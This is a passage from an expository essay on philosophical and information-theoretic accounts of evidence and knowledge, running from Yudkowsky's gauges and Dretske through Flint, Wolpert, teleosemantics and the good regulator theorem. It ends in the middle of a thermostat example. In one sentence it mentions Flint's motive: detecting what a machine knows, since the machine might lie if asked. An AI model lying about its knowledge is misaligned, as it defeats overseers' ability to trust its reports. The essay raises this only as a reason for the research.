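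The stuck gauge looks much better if the coin comes from a bag in which nine coins in ten lie heads up. It is then right nine times in ten, as often as the working gauge, but its reading still doesn't change the user's initial odds of 9 to 1 on heads. A heads reading from the working gauge raises those odds to 81 to 1, and a tails reading lowers them to even. The gauges differ only in what they would have shown if the coin had been the other way up.

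A changing display isn't enough either. If a gauge's display were set by tossing a separate coin, it would show tails half the time whichever way the coin under the cup had landed, so its likelihood ratio would also be 1 to 1.

The user may not know whether the gauge is stuck. Suppose there is an even chance that it is, and the coin is fair. A heads reading then has probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 if the coin is heads, and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55 if it is tails, a ratio of only about 1.7 to 1. A tails reading still favours tails by the full 9 to 1, because only a working gauge can show tails. The same reading can therefore give two people different amounts of evidence, which is why Yudkowsky's technical definition includes the person's current uncertainty.

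He applies the point to beliefs that people praise one another for holding unconditionally. He argues that someone who would hold the same belief whatever they saw is as blind on that subject as someone whose retina always ended up in the same state.

### Beliefs as evidence for other people

If a person's belief about their shoelaces varies with the state of the shoelaces, then the belief is itself evidence about them. When the person says "My shoelaces are untied" over the phone, their words depend on the belief, which depends on the laces. Hearing those words extends the causal chain to a friend who has never seen the shoes, so the friend's belief becomes correlated with the laces too.

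Each imperfect link weakens the correlation. Suppose that a second 90% gauge reads the first gauge's display instead of the coin. It matches the coin when both gauges are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. It carries about 0.32 bits about the coin, down from 0.531. In a row of ten such gauges, the last matches the coin about 55% of the time and carries less than a hundredth of a bit.

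Yudkowsky concludes that rational beliefs should be contagious among honest people who believe each other to be honest. If a belief is no evidence for others, he argues, it isn't correlated with the facts, and the person who holds it should drop it too. He is therefore suspicious of anyone who claims good reasons that can't be passed on. His conclusion is too strong as a test of a single belief, because the listener also has to think the speaker competent. A person with excellent eyesight, for example, may be unable to prove it over the phone.

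In *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a summary of his book on information and the mind, Dretske (1983) describes a man who believes almost anything he hears. The man looks out and sees three elephants in a backyard. Dretske holds that he knows they are there, because seeing them caused his belief. Yet his word is poor evidence, since he might have said the same after hearing a tall story. If he would believe in the elephants with probability 1 when they were there and 0.8 when they weren't, his report has a likelihood ratio of only 1.25 to 1. A listener who also knew that he had just looked out of the window could give the report much more weight. The strength of a belief as evidence depends on all the ways the person might have come to hold it, and on how much the listener knows about which one it was.

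### Maps without minds

The alignment researcher John Wentworth tries to state the same idea without mentioning people or beliefs. His post *Cartographic Processes* starts from the fact that street maps of New York don't form spontaneously. Something has to take in data from the streets and produce the map, and Wentworth calls any such chain of cause and effect a cartographic process. The map matches its territory if some class of questions about the territory can be translated into questions about the map whose answers reliably predict the true answers. For a street map, these include how far apart two places are and which streets connect, but the map may be useless for other questions, such as how crowded the streets are.

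A digital thermometer is a simpler example. The territory is the average kinetic energy of the air molecules in a room, the map is the number on the display, and the process connecting them runs through the air and the circuits. This process works whether or not anyone looks at the display.

A thermostat is a thermometer with the map and the territory swapped. Its temperature setting is the territory, the air in the room is the map, and the sensor, controls and heater make the air match the setting. Someone who reads the setting learns roughly how warm the room is, although the room's temperature didn't cause the setting. The reader can use a causal connection whether it runs from the room to the device or from the device to the room.

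Wentworth's account is only a sketch. He leaves open how to work out, from a description of a cartographic process, which queries its map can answer. He also suspects that probability can be interpreted without an endless series of trials or an agent outside the world, but he doesn't know how.

### Dretske's definition of information

Mutual information is an average over all the signals that might arrive. Dretske wanted to define what one particular signal tells its receiver, which nobody can average. There is no average, he points out, of the news that his grandmother had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married. On his definition, a signal r carries the information that s is F when

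P(s is F | r, k) = 1 and P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. A car's fuel gauge carries the information that there is some petrol left only if, given the reading, it is certain that there is. Background knowledge can add to what a signal carries. Suppose a chess player learns that the opponent's knight isn't on a certain square. If the player already knows that the opponent's own pieces occupy all but one of the other squares the knight could have reached, the same signal carries the information about where it is.

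These probabilities have to come from lawful dependence. If a man happens to dial a number whenever a stranger elsewhere dials another, the ringing of the stranger's call carries no information about the man. A thermometer that reads 72°F carries information about its own room but not about another room that happens to be just as warm, because only a change in its own room would have changed the reading. Yudkowsky requires that the event happen differently depending on the state of what it is evidence about.

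By Dretske's standard, the 90% gauge never carries the information that the coin is heads, even though it carries 0.531 bits about the coin. Dretske gives three reasons for requiring a probability of 1. First, with a threshold of 0.9, a signal could carry the information that s is F and the information that s is G, each with a probability of 0.91, but not the information that s is both, since the probability of both is only 0.83 if the two are independent. Second, a lower threshold would break the xerox principle, that a copy of a copy carries the information in the original. In the chain of gauges, each link is 90% reliable, but two links together are only 82% reliable. Third, any lower threshold would be arbitrary, and a signal could then carry information without being enough for knowledge. If 94 balls in a bag are red and 6 are white, somebody who draws one without looking doesn't know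 that it is red.

But real instruments are never perfectly reliable. A voltmeter can have a weak or broken spring, or a prankster might interfere with it. Dretske replies that every calculation of information has to hold some conditions fixed. He calls these channel conditions, and the chance of their failing counts as zero. Engineers treat a good voltmeter as noiseless on the same basis. He compares this to calling a room empty despite the dust and air molecules in it. If every logical possibility counted, no signal would carry any information.

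This deals with broken springs, but not with the 90% gauge, whose errors are a normal part of how it works. Dretske can accept that result because he is defining what knowledge requires, and a person who reads the gauge has good evidence that the coin is heads without knowing it. The likelihood ratio is the better tool for such noisy evidence. But his reply has a drawback. If a gauge is always right unless its battery is low, whether it carries the information that the coin is heads depends on whether a low battery counts as a real possibility, and the gauge's current physical state doesn't settle that. Dretske admits that there is "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in this, and answers that our ordinary concept of knowledge contains the same element.

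He also has to explain error, since nothing false can be information in his sense. He does this by separating a type of structure from its instances. Blue ink on a map means water because mapmakers use blue ink to carry information about water, and a blue patch still means water when the mapmaker has put it in the wrong place. Similarly, a child who learns what a bird is from examples and corrections develops a brain structure that responds to birds. If an aeroplane later triggers that structure, the child falsely believes that the aeroplane is a bird. So what a belief is about depends partly on how the brain learned it, not only on what it correlates with now.

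### Causal and tracking theories of knowledge

Dretske defines knowledge as belief caused by information. Philosophers proposed several related theories after Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a well-supported belief can be true by luck. In one of his cases, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He picks a city at random and infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. Jones's car turns out to be rented, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith's belief is therefore true and well supported, but it isn't knowledge.

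In *A Causal Theory of Knowing*, Goldman (1967) argues that Smith lacks knowledge because his belief has no causal connection to Brown's whereabouts, the fact that makes it true. Goldman also imagines a mountain that erupted long ago. Someone removed all the lava, and a century later another man, who had never heard of the eruption, spread lava around to make it look as if there had been one. A visitor who sees this lava and infers an eruption is right, but doesn't know that the mountain erupted. The lava is still evidence of an eruption, because lava is far more common where volcanoes have erupted than where they haven't. Goldman's theory concerns the causal history of a particular belief, while a likelihood ratio compares how probable an observation is if the belief is true with how probable it is if the belief is false.

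A causal connection isn't enough for knowledge either. Suppose a reporter's story is true, but the newspaper accidentally prints the opposite, and a reader misses the word "not" and so believes the truth. Goldman denies that the reader knows it, and requires that a person who infers something from evidence correctly reconstruct the important links in the causal chain. In *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976), he dropped the requirement of a causal connection with the fact and asked instead whether a reliable process produced the belief.

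Robert Nozick's 1981 tracking theory uses a condition called sensitivity. As Clarke-Doane (2016) states it in *What Is the Benacerraf Problem?*, a belief is sensitive if the person wouldn't have held it, using the same method, had it been false. A belief based on the stuck gauge clearly fails this condition. The 90% gauge is harder to judge, because if the coin had been tails, the gauge would only probably have shown tails. Sensitivity is a yes-or-no condition, so it can't express probability the way a likelihood ratio can.

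### Common causes

People can know things about the future, so a fact doesn't have to cause the belief in it. A barometer reading is evidence of a coming storm because the state of the atmosphere affects both, even though neither causes the other.

Goldman's theory allows for such cases. A man tells a friend on Sunday that he will go downtown on Monday, and he does. His intention caused both the trip and the friend's belief, and Goldman accepts this as a suitable connection. In a variation, the man changes his mind, but kidnappers force him downtown. The friend's belief is still true, but the man's intention no longer explains the trip, so Goldman says that the friend didn't know. The man's statement was evidence in both cases, since people who announce a trip are more likely to make one.

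Yudkowsky's definition also covers common causes, because it requires links of cause and effect but doesn't specify their direction. Two 90% gauges that read the same coin agree 82% of the time, so each carries about 0.32 bits about the other, although neither affects the other. The second gauge in the chain carried the same amount of information about the coin. The two arrangements differ when somebody interferes. Forcing a gauge's display to show tails will usually change a second gauge that reads the display, but not one that reads the coin.

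An observer who only wants to predict can rely on a correlation without knowing where it came from, but an agent that wants to change something needs to know. Joint AIXI runs into this problem when it treats its own press of a disconnected button as evidence of a reward. Common causes also produce a great many correlations, which is one reason critics such as Alex Flint doubt that correlation is enough for knowledge.

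### What arithmetic correlates with

In 1973 Paul Benacerraf posed a well-known problem for mathematical platonism, the view that numbers are real abstract objects outside space and time. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Benacerraf Problem of Mathematical Truth and Knowledge* explains that such objects can't cause anything, so if knowledge requires causal contact, nobody knows any arithmetic. Goldman had limited his theory to empirical knowledge, and Dretske limits his to facts that could have been otherwise. Dretske has to, because 2 + 2 = 4 already has a probability of 1 before any signal arrives, so no signal can meet the second half of his definition.

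A reader put a version of the objection to Yudkowsky, saying that he couldn't conceive of 2 + 2 = 4 being false and that his belief in it was perhaps unconditional. In *How to Convince Me That 2 + 2 = 3*, Yudkowsky replies that belief in an unconditional fact need not itself be unconditional. If he set two earplugs next to two others and found three, with none having vanished, and his mental arithmetic, his calculator and everyone else agreed on three, he would conclude that his memory of 2 + 2 = 4 was wrong. He once had no opinion about the sum, and some process led his brain to store 4 rather than 7. In *A Priori* he adds that mental arithmetic is a physical process too, so a person who trusts the result is in effect observing their own brain as evidence.

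*Paper review: Mathematical Truth*, a post about Benacerraf's article, points out a gap in this reply. Earplugs can cause beliefs about what happens when one puts two objects with two more, but if numbers are separate, abstract objects, those beliefs aren't yet knowledge of numbers. Hartry Field later posed the problem without assuming a causal theory of knowledge. He asked platonists to explain why mathematicians' beliefs match the mathematical facts so well. Proofs account for most of the match, but they start from axioms, and it is unclear why mathematicians would tend to accept true axioms. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Øystein Linnebo's reply that some correlations have good non-causal explanations.

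David Lewis argued that causal contact matters only because it makes beliefs vary with the facts, and necessary truths don't vary. But on that view any belief in a necessary truth is sensitive, no matter how the person formed it. Clarke-Doane discusses a machine much like the stuck gauge. It sorts sentences into logically valid and invalid ones, and independent checks have confirmed its past results. It then jams on "valid" for five sentences. If those sentences are valid, they couldn't have been invalid, so the machine's verdict of "valid" couldn't have been wrong. Yet someone who learns about the jam seems to lose all reason to trust those five results. Clarke-Doane suggests this is because the machine could easily have received an invalid sentence instead, and would have called it valid too.

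The correlation view can use the same idea by varying the question while the mathematical facts stay fixed. When the sum changes, a working calculator's display changes along with the right answer, while a calculator stuck on 4 is right about 2 + 2 and wrong about most other sums. This fits Wentworth's definition, in which a map has to answer a whole class of queries. It also fits Yudkowsky's, since a person can be uncertain about a sum even though the answer couldn't be different. Varying the question explains how a calculator's display can be evidence about arithmetic. But a calculator only applies rules that people built into it, so this doesn't explain why mathematicians tend to accept true axioms, which is what Field asks.

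## Why correlation may not be enough for knowledge

A physical state can be evidence about something even if nothing ever uses it. Critics of the correlation view doubt that such a state amounts to knowledge. In *Problems facing a correspondence theory of knowledge*, Alex Flint (2021) turns this doubt into a test by imagining a sealed shipping container with animals, plants and computers moving about inside. Somebody claims that knowledge is accumulating in one region of the container, and Flint asks what would have to be true of the matter inside for the claim to be right.

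Flint asks the same question about a patch of Conway's Game of Life. The person checking the claim doesn't know how the knowledge is encoded, where any agent begins or ends, or which parts are computing. A definition of knowledge can't start from ideas like "agent" and "computer", though it may build up to them. It must also be broad enough that nothing can have goal-directed influence over the future without accumulating knowledge.

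His motive is AI safety. He wants to be able to tell whether a robot vacuum cleaner has learned a lot about human psychology, even if it hasn't yet acted on that knowledge. Asking the machine wouldn't help if it might be lying.

### Flint's four definitions

One possible definition is that knowledge accumulates in a region as the region comes to look more like its surroundings, as a sheet of paper does when someone draws a map on it. This definition excludes a map of a coastline stored in a computer's memory, because the stored map is a pattern of electric charges that doesn't look like the coastline.

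Mutual information avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the region encodes anything. To measure it, one would run the container many times with an object in a different place each time, and check how well the final state of the region predicts where the object was. If a computer finds the object with its camera and stores the position, the mutual information rises, whatever format the computer uses.

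But the light that reaches the camera also strikes the computer's metal case, where a photon may excite an electron or break a chemical bond, so the case gains information about the object too. Flint argues that even a rock orbiting the Earth acquires enormous mutual information with human affairs, because photons bouncing off the planet leave traces on its surface. Yudkowsky didn't count a rock struck by light from a shoelace as evidence about the lace, but a definition in terms of physics must include the microscopic differences that the light makes.

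One commenter on Flint's post accepts the conclusion, saying that the rock knows about human affairs when considered as a quantum object, but not as an ordinary lump of stone. Another asks how knowledge could then ever be absent.

Noise could hide some of the rock's information. An atom whose state depends on both the object and an unrelated random event may reveal nothing on its own, like a single card in the monument example. But if a second atom has recorded the random event, the two together can reveal where the object was.

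Self-knowledge is a separate problem. Any object already has the maximum possible mutual information with itself, so a computer that examines its own chips and draws their circuit diagram doesn't gain any.

*Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, a later post in Flint's series, tries to exclude the rock by counting only information held in digital abstraction layers. Such a layer sorts a system's detailed physical states into groups, so that knowing the current group is enough to predict the next one. The electrons in a memory cell can be arranged in a vast number of ways, for example, but a programmer only needs to know whether the cell is "high" or "low". In DNA, the groups are the four bases, which carry two bits each. Most groupings don't have this property. Knowing whether each row of a Game of Life grid has an odd or even number of live cells isn't enough to predict which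 it will have at the next step. On this definition, knowledge accumulates when the groups in a region gain mutual information with the detailed state of the whole system, so stray marks on a rock don't count.

If mutual information is enough for knowledge, a data recorder has knowledge, which is Flint's counterexample. Suppose a vacuum cleaner stores a million bits of video of a room, uses them to work out a 20-bit description of where the furniture is, and then deletes the video. (These numbers are invented.) Its mutual information with the room could have been as high as a million bits before the deletion, and is at most 20 bits afterward. Even if it keeps the video, working out the description can't add any mutual information, because everything in the description was already in the video. Yet the machine uses the description to steer around the sofa, so mutual information doesn't measure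 what is gained by turning data into something usable.

Flint hoped that abstraction layers would at least solve the problem of self-knowledge, but he accepted a reader's correction. The detailed state completely determines the group, so the mutual information between them equals the entropy of the group, which needn't rise when a computer learns about its own circuits.

His last candidate defines knowledge by its effect on action. *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* describes a computer that scans the sky for a satellite and has only enough power to send it one message. At first, the computer's chance of success is about the same wherever the satellite is. By the time it is ready to transmit, it has committed to one position and will fail if the satellite is anywhere else. Gaining knowledge has made its success more dependent on how the world is.

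One possible test for knowledge is whether performance drops when the environment suddenly changes. Suppose a go-kart with a camera and a planning computer is approaching a right turn. If we freeze the world, replace the right turn with a left turn, and let the kart continue, it will do worse than if it had been approaching a left turn all along, because it has already begun to commit to turning right. The average loss of performance over many such swaps measures how much knowledge the kart had accumulated. A cruder kart that drives straight until it hits a wall and then corrects its course does equally well with or without the swap, even if it saves all its sensor data to a hard drive. The test therefore doesn't count recording data as knowledge.

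However, damage can look like knowledge on this test. If hitting the walls of a right turn had bent the crude kart's wheels so that it pulled to the right, it too would do worse after the swap.

Flint gives up the definition for another reason. A ship's crew draws an accurate chart of a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone uses the chart. Nobody's actions depend on it, so by this definition no knowledge accumulates. But anyone who had gone aboard could have seen the crew drawing the chart, and Flint thinks it would be strange to deny that the chart was knowledge.

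### Knowledge that someone could use

Several replies to *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* suggest asking what somebody could do with a record instead of what anyone did with it. One borrows a model from economics, in which an agent chooses an action for every possible state of the world. Missing information constrains the agent, because it must choose the same action in any two states it can't tell apart. For example, a medieval smith who can't distinguish two kinds of iron has to treat them identically. A note identifying which kind he has removes the constraint, whether or not he uses it. Similarly, the chart gave the ship's crew new options, even though the storm prevented them from taking any.

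Another commenter proposes that a region contains knowledge about a coastline for a given helmsman if he could look at that region instead of the coast and still steer by the coastline's shape. A chart on the seabed qualifies because he could use it after only a small change, moving it onto his ship. But the commenter sees a difficulty with a helmsman on the other side of the world, who has no use for this chart. Making him use it would require changing his goals as well as moving the chart.

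A third reply is that people call a chart knowledge because they expect that somebody can read it. If so, whether the chart contains knowledge depends on the world around it as well as on the ink.

Accessibility also comes in degrees. Ten thousand hours of video taken from ships might contain the shape of a coastline, but a navigator would have to do a lot of work to extract it. Chloe Thompson, replying to Flint's first post, tried to measure accessibility with algorithmic complexity K, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. If x describes the coastline and r describes the chart, the knowledge in r about x would be K(x) − K(x | r), or how much shorter the program for x becomes when it is given r as input. She soon noticed that this doesn't measure how hard the information is to use, because a very short program can take a very long time to run. The product of two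 huge prime numbers determines both primes, and a short program can find them, but it may take longer to finish than anyone could wait.

Simplicity is not enough either. Flint compares a textbook of Newtonian mechanics with a piece of wood on which someone has carved the Moon's position each night. The carvings are simpler, but the textbook lets its reader do far more.

We could judge a record by what someone could do with it. This test handles the sunken chart better than Flint's own definition does, and also explains why a chart is more useful than raw video. But the result depends on who reads the record. The rock contains no knowledge for a sailor, but a sufficiently powerful intelligence could learn a great deal about human affairs from it. Flint accepts that knowledge is related to a goal, but he still wants to say that an alien artefact, carefully inscribed so that any intelligent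 species could decode it, differs objectively from an ordinary rock.

### Answering questions about what one knows

David Wolpert also uses a rock as a counterexample, but against a different theory. In epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, a standard approach starts with all possible histories of the universe. For each history, a "knowledge operator" specifies which histories the agent can't rule out. The agent knows that it is raining in London if it is raining there in every history it can't rule out. In *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert (2017) points out that this approach lets us give a knowledge operator to a rock on the Moon. The rock is warmer in sunlight, so we can define its operator to rule out darkness whenever the rock is hot. The rock then "knows" whether it is in sunlight.

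Wolpert thinks the theory leaves out the ability to answer questions. He argues that any sentient agent that knows something can correctly answer arbitrary questions about what it knows, at least implicitly, and that a lunar rock can't. Suppose an astronaut claims she can observe the rock's temperature. For any value L, she must be able to consider the question "Is the temperature L?", then observe the rock, then answer yes if it is L and no if it isn't. She must do this in every possible history in which she considers the question. If she needs a thermometer, it counts as part of her. Wolpert formalizes this requirement as an "inference device", which consists of a question function and an answer function.

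The requirement also removes the standard theory's odd implication that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Under that theory, if someone honestly tells an agent the product of two huge primes, the agent must "know" the primes, even without a computer. On Wolpert's account, an agent may know A and know that A implies B without knowing B, a distinction that Thompson's measure does not make.

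A data recorder that can only play back its files fails Wolpert's requirement, but one with a program that can search them and answer questions might pass. The requirement therefore takes information processing into account, while mutual information does not. The requirement is less useful for Flint's shipping container, where the investigator doesn't know which physical states count as questions and which as answers. Wolpert also assumes that the agent isn't lying, but Flint fears that a machine might lie.

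### Scrambling the correlation

In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) propose a physical way to distinguish useful information from useless information without a question or a reader. In an experiment, usually an imaginary one, one breaks the correlation between a system and its environment, leaves everything else alone, and sees whether the system becomes worse at maintaining itself. They call the information the system needs to maintain itself "semantic", or meaningful, and the rest "syntactic".

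For instance, some birds hide food in a forest and remember where. If someone moved them at random between forests, each bird would still have a normal memory and each forest hidden food, but the memories would no longer match the hiding places, so more birds would die within a year. Rocks swapped between fields would crumble no faster, and hurricanes would last about as long after an hour in another place with warm water and cool air. By this standard, birds have valuable information about their surroundings, but rocks and hurricanes have hardly any.

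Two systems can have equal mutual information with their environment but differ in semantic information, as in the following example with invented numbers. Each of many dishes has food on the left or the right, with equal probability. Every dish also has two cells, each containing a molecule whose shape always matches the side with the food, so each cell carries 1 bit about where the food is. The first cell swims to the side its molecule matches. The second cell's molecule isn't connected to anything, so that cell drifts to one side at random. A cell that reaches the food has a 90% chance of surviving the day, and a cell that doesn't has a 10% chance.

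Before scrambling, the first cell always finds food, so it survives 90% of the time. The second finds it half the time and survives with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%. Shuffling the molecules between dishes makes each one match the food only by chance. The first cell's survival rate then falls to 50%, while the second cell's stays at 50%, so the first cell's bit had raised its survival rate by 40 percentage points and the second cell's had made no difference.

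A mutant cell that swims away from food would survive only 10% of the time, and scrambling its molecule would raise this to 50%. Its information therefore has negative value, which is how Kolchinsky and Wolpert account for a system that misrepresents the world. They define the amount of semantic information separately, as the least mutual information a system can keep without a change in its viability, their term for how well it maintains itself. The mutant has 1 bit of semantic information, like the healthy swimmer, because that bit affects its survival.

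To find this minimum, they scramble part of the information by merging some states of the environment, so that the system can't distinguish them. In one of their models, food is in one of five places in a row, and an agent in the middle knows which, so it has log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of information. The agent can eat any food within one step of it, so it doesn't need to know which of the three middle places the food is in. Merging those places leaves three possibilities, with probabilities of 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and an entropy of about 1.37 bits, which is the meaningful part of the information. *Semantic Information in a model of Resource Gathering Agents* (2023) applied the method to a simulated forager by gradually making its sensor less reliable. At first, the forager could lose some of the information it received without becoming any less able to survive.

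The scientist still has to choose where the system ends, how long to watch it, which population of systems and environments to consider, and how to measure viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert normally measure viability as the negative of the entropy of the system's state, because living things occupy a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of their atoms. They acknowledge that low entropy doesn't guarantee survival, and that a rhinoceros and a human both have it. If the scientist can say which states count as alive, they can instead use the probability of staying alive, as in the example of the cells. Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit that the scientist chooses viability, but argue that this is less arbitrary than assigning the system a goal, because viability applies to any physical system and nearly every long-term goal requires continued existence.

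Survival seems too narrow a standard for knowledge, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert don't offer it as one. An astronomer who knows the distance to a galaxy might live just as long without knowing it. *Causal Leverage Density* (2024) raises a similar objection about meaning. Scrambling the Buddha's teachings could have changed the history of the Earth enormously without affecting how long he lived or how many descendants he had. The paper proposes comparing how the world develops with and without the information, instead of how well its carrier survives. This test counts the Buddha's teachings as meaningful, but a standard based on influence alone is very easy to meet, because in a chaotic system such as the weather, scrambling almost any detail can change what happens later.

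### What a state is for

Teleosemantics instead holds that what a state represents depends on its function, or on the function of the systems that produce or use it. Most of its supporters take a thing's function to be whatever past selection favoured it for doing, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. Hearts are for pumping blood because pumping blood helped ancestral animals reproduce. A diseased heart still has this function even if it can't perform it. The selection needn't be genetic. The philosopher Ruth Millikan, who developed one of the main versions in 1984, also allows for selection among ideas that people pass on, and others include learning.

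The theory can explain error because a thing can fail to perform its function. A frog snaps at small black spots because, in its ancestors' environment, these were usually flies. When an experimenter flicks a lead pellet past the frog, its visual state misrepresents the pellet as a fly. A theory based only on current correlation could not easily explain why the state doesn't just mean "fly or pellet".

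Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, adopts a broader version in *Teleosemantics!*, where a symbol's meaning is what it "has been optimized to accurately reflect". The optimiser can be evolution, a person or a learning algorithm. His main argument is that mutual information is symmetric, so a coast carries as much information about its chart as the chart does about the coast, but only the chart represents anything. Demski's explanation is that somebody adjusted the chart to fit the coast.

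He also considers a rival theory, in which a map is about whatever it fits best. A blindfolded person in Paris who thinks she is in London may have a detailed mental map of her surroundings that is entirely wrong. The map fits London better than Paris, but she has false beliefs about where she is, not true beliefs about London. Demski thinks we get the right result if we ask what each belief was optimised to reflect, which doesn't depend on how well her other beliefs fit.

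Lies are harder to explain if words get their meaning from being chosen to fit the facts, because someone who lies that "the sun is green today" hasn't chosen the words that way. *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, a later post, suggests that the words get their meaning from a whole society's efforts to keep language accurate, including its norms against lying and misusing words.

Teleosemantics excludes the rock because nothing selected or adjusted its atoms to match human affairs. But it is a theory of what a state represents, and an inaccurate map still represents its coast. Knowledge would also require at least that the map be accurate and that its accuracy not be luck. Teleosemantics also doesn't distinguish a data recorder from a useful model, since engineers design both to match the world.

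### The lost chart and the lucky state

Teleosemantics deals with the sunken chart most easily of these proposals. The crew drew the chart to match the coast, so it represents the coast whether or not anyone reads it. For Wolpert, a chart alone can't answer questions, but the navigator who consulted it could, so the knowledge aboard was lost when the ship sank. Flint himself describes the case this way.

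The scrambling test gives a less stable answer. If the ship is certain to sink, shuffling its chart with charts of other coasts makes no difference to its survival, so the chart carries no semantic information. But suppose the ship belongs to a fleet in which a storm sinks one ship in ten before it can use its chart. Shuffling all the charts would wreck some of the other ships, so across the fleet the charts do carry semantic information. The sunken ship is the same in both calculations, which differ only in whether we consider it alone or as part of the fleet. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that their measures are relative to such choices, but this means that examining the ship alone can't settle whether its chart was meaningful.

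Useful states that arise by chance cause the opposite difficulty. The usual example is Swampman, an exact copy of a living person that forms in a swamp by accident. He walks, talks and avoids the deep water. But he has no ancestors and has learned nothing, so if meaning requires a history of selection, his thoughts aren't about anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most teleological theories allow two physically identical individuals to differ in what their states represent.

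Demski compares Swampman with a cloud of gas whose atoms briefly spell out "1+1=2". Neither the gas nor the newly formed Swampman means anything if meaning requires a history of optimisation, but both do if a state only has to be structured as if something had optimised it. Demski thinks one can choose either condition. He mentions the philosopher David Papineau's reply that teleosemantics resembles the claim that water is H₂O, and so needn't cover imaginary cases. Demski adds that Swampman's brain would start correcting his thoughts as soon as he looked around, so they would soon acquire a history of optimisation, whereas the gas would disperse.

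Kolchinsky and Wolpert want a definition of information that doesn't depend on a system's origins. A bacterium that formed by accident but reliably swam towards food would meet it. But a cell that merely happened to contain a molecule of the right shape would carry no information, because across many such cells the molecule would match the food only half the time. Wolpert likewise requires the right answer in every history under consideration, so one lucky answer isn't enough. Swampman can therefore know that there is a tree in front of him. Whether he knows the capital of France is less clear, because it depends on which histories someone chooses to include. He gives the right answer in every history where his brain formed exactly as it did, but not in most of those where the accident went slightly differently.

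James Diacoumis, whose comment prompted Demski's post, suggests looking at how a state works instead of where it came from. A frog's visual system produces a state and its tongue muscles use it, which in his view gives the state its content. Swampman has such producers and users inside him, but the gas has neither. The suggestion gives up the history that teleosemantics began with, and Diacoumis acknowledges that it leaves another problem open. If several systems can use the same state in different ways, it may be unclear without a history of selection which of them determines what the state represents.

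## Inference as an observer's interpretation of a physical system

A regulator is anything that acts on a system to keep some outcome steady, as a thermostat does with a room's temperature. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed to prove that a regulator as successful and as simple as possible has to be a model of the system it regulates. If they were right, anyone could watch a physical thing succeed and conclude that it models its surroundings, without knowing its history or asking it questions. They concluded that the brain, as a regulator for its owner's survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

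### What the 1970 theorem proves

In Conant and Ashby's set-up, the system's state (the weather outside, say) and the regulator's response together determine the outcome. Regulation succeeds when the outcome has the lowest possible entropy, so that it is much the same every time.

An optimal regulator never chooses at random between responses that lead to different outcomes, because making a common outcome more common at the expense of a rarer one always lowers entropy. *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem* gives an example with three equally likely system states, in one of which the regulator tosses a coin between two such responses. One outcome then occurs five times in six and the other one time in six, which gives an entropy of about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always chose the response that leads to the common outcome, the entropy would be zero. An optimal regulator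 may still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby set such regulators aside as "unnecessarily complex". The remaining optimal regulators make exactly one response to each state of the system.

The Good Regulator Theorem is much weaker than its title. A regulator that does the same thing in every state meets the condition of making exactly one response to each state, and in some set-ups it is optimal, but it is hard to see what it models. The theorem also defines a good regulator as one that keeps the entropy of outcomes low, whether or not those outcomes are desirable, so a thermostat that reliably heats the room to 350°F counts as good. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth called the original paper's opening perhaps "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen" in mathematics.

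Wentworth repaired the theorem by giving the regulator a memory and more than one task. According to a reader's summary in the discussion of *Fixing the good regulator theorem*, the regulator receives some data, stores a summary and loses the data, and only then learns which task it faces. If every difference in what the data reveal about the system could matter for some task, the summary has to keep everything they reveal. For example, suppose a regulator sees two readings from the 90% gauge and must later accept or refuse a bet on the coin at odds it doesn't yet know. It has to remember whether it saw two heads, two tails or one of each, because these give different probabilities, but it can forget the order. If it only had to call heads or tails at even odds, it would be enough to remember one favoured side.

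### Beliefs read off from successful regulation

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) keep the single task but change what "model" means. Conant and Ashby looked for a resemblance between the regulator's behaviour and the system's, whereas Virgo and colleagues ask whether an observer could assign beliefs to the regulator's states so that the beliefs change as a reasonable person's would.

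An agent and its environment can be modeled as two machines that affect each other in steps. In each step, the agent's state determines its action. That action and the environment's state determine the environment's next state and a sensor reading. The reading and the agent's old state then determine the agent's new state.

The observer then specifies a good set, which contains the pairs of agent state and environment state that count as satisfactory. It can concern the environment (a warm room), the agent itself (a healthy body temperature) or both. The agent is a good regulator if there is a regulating set, a non-empty collection of pairs inside the good set that the two machines never leave once they are in it. The belief map comes straight from the regulating set R:

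beliefs in agent state x = all environment states y for which the pair (x, y) is in R

An example thermostat has two states, "heating" and "idle". In each step, the room warms by one degree if the thermostat is heating and cools by one degree if it is idle. The sensor then reads "cold" at 19°C or below, which sets the thermostat to heating, and "warm" at 20°C or above, which sets it to idle. Temperatures from 18°C to 21°C are good.

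A heating thermostat in a room at 21 pushes the temperature up to 22, so that pair can't be in the regulating set. Neither can idle at 18, which leads to 17. The other six pairs all lead to one another. Heating at 20, for instance, leads to idle at 21, then idle at 20, then heating at 19. They form the largest regulating set, and its belief map is:

- heating: the temperature is 18, 19 or 20
- idle: the temperature is 19, 20 or 21

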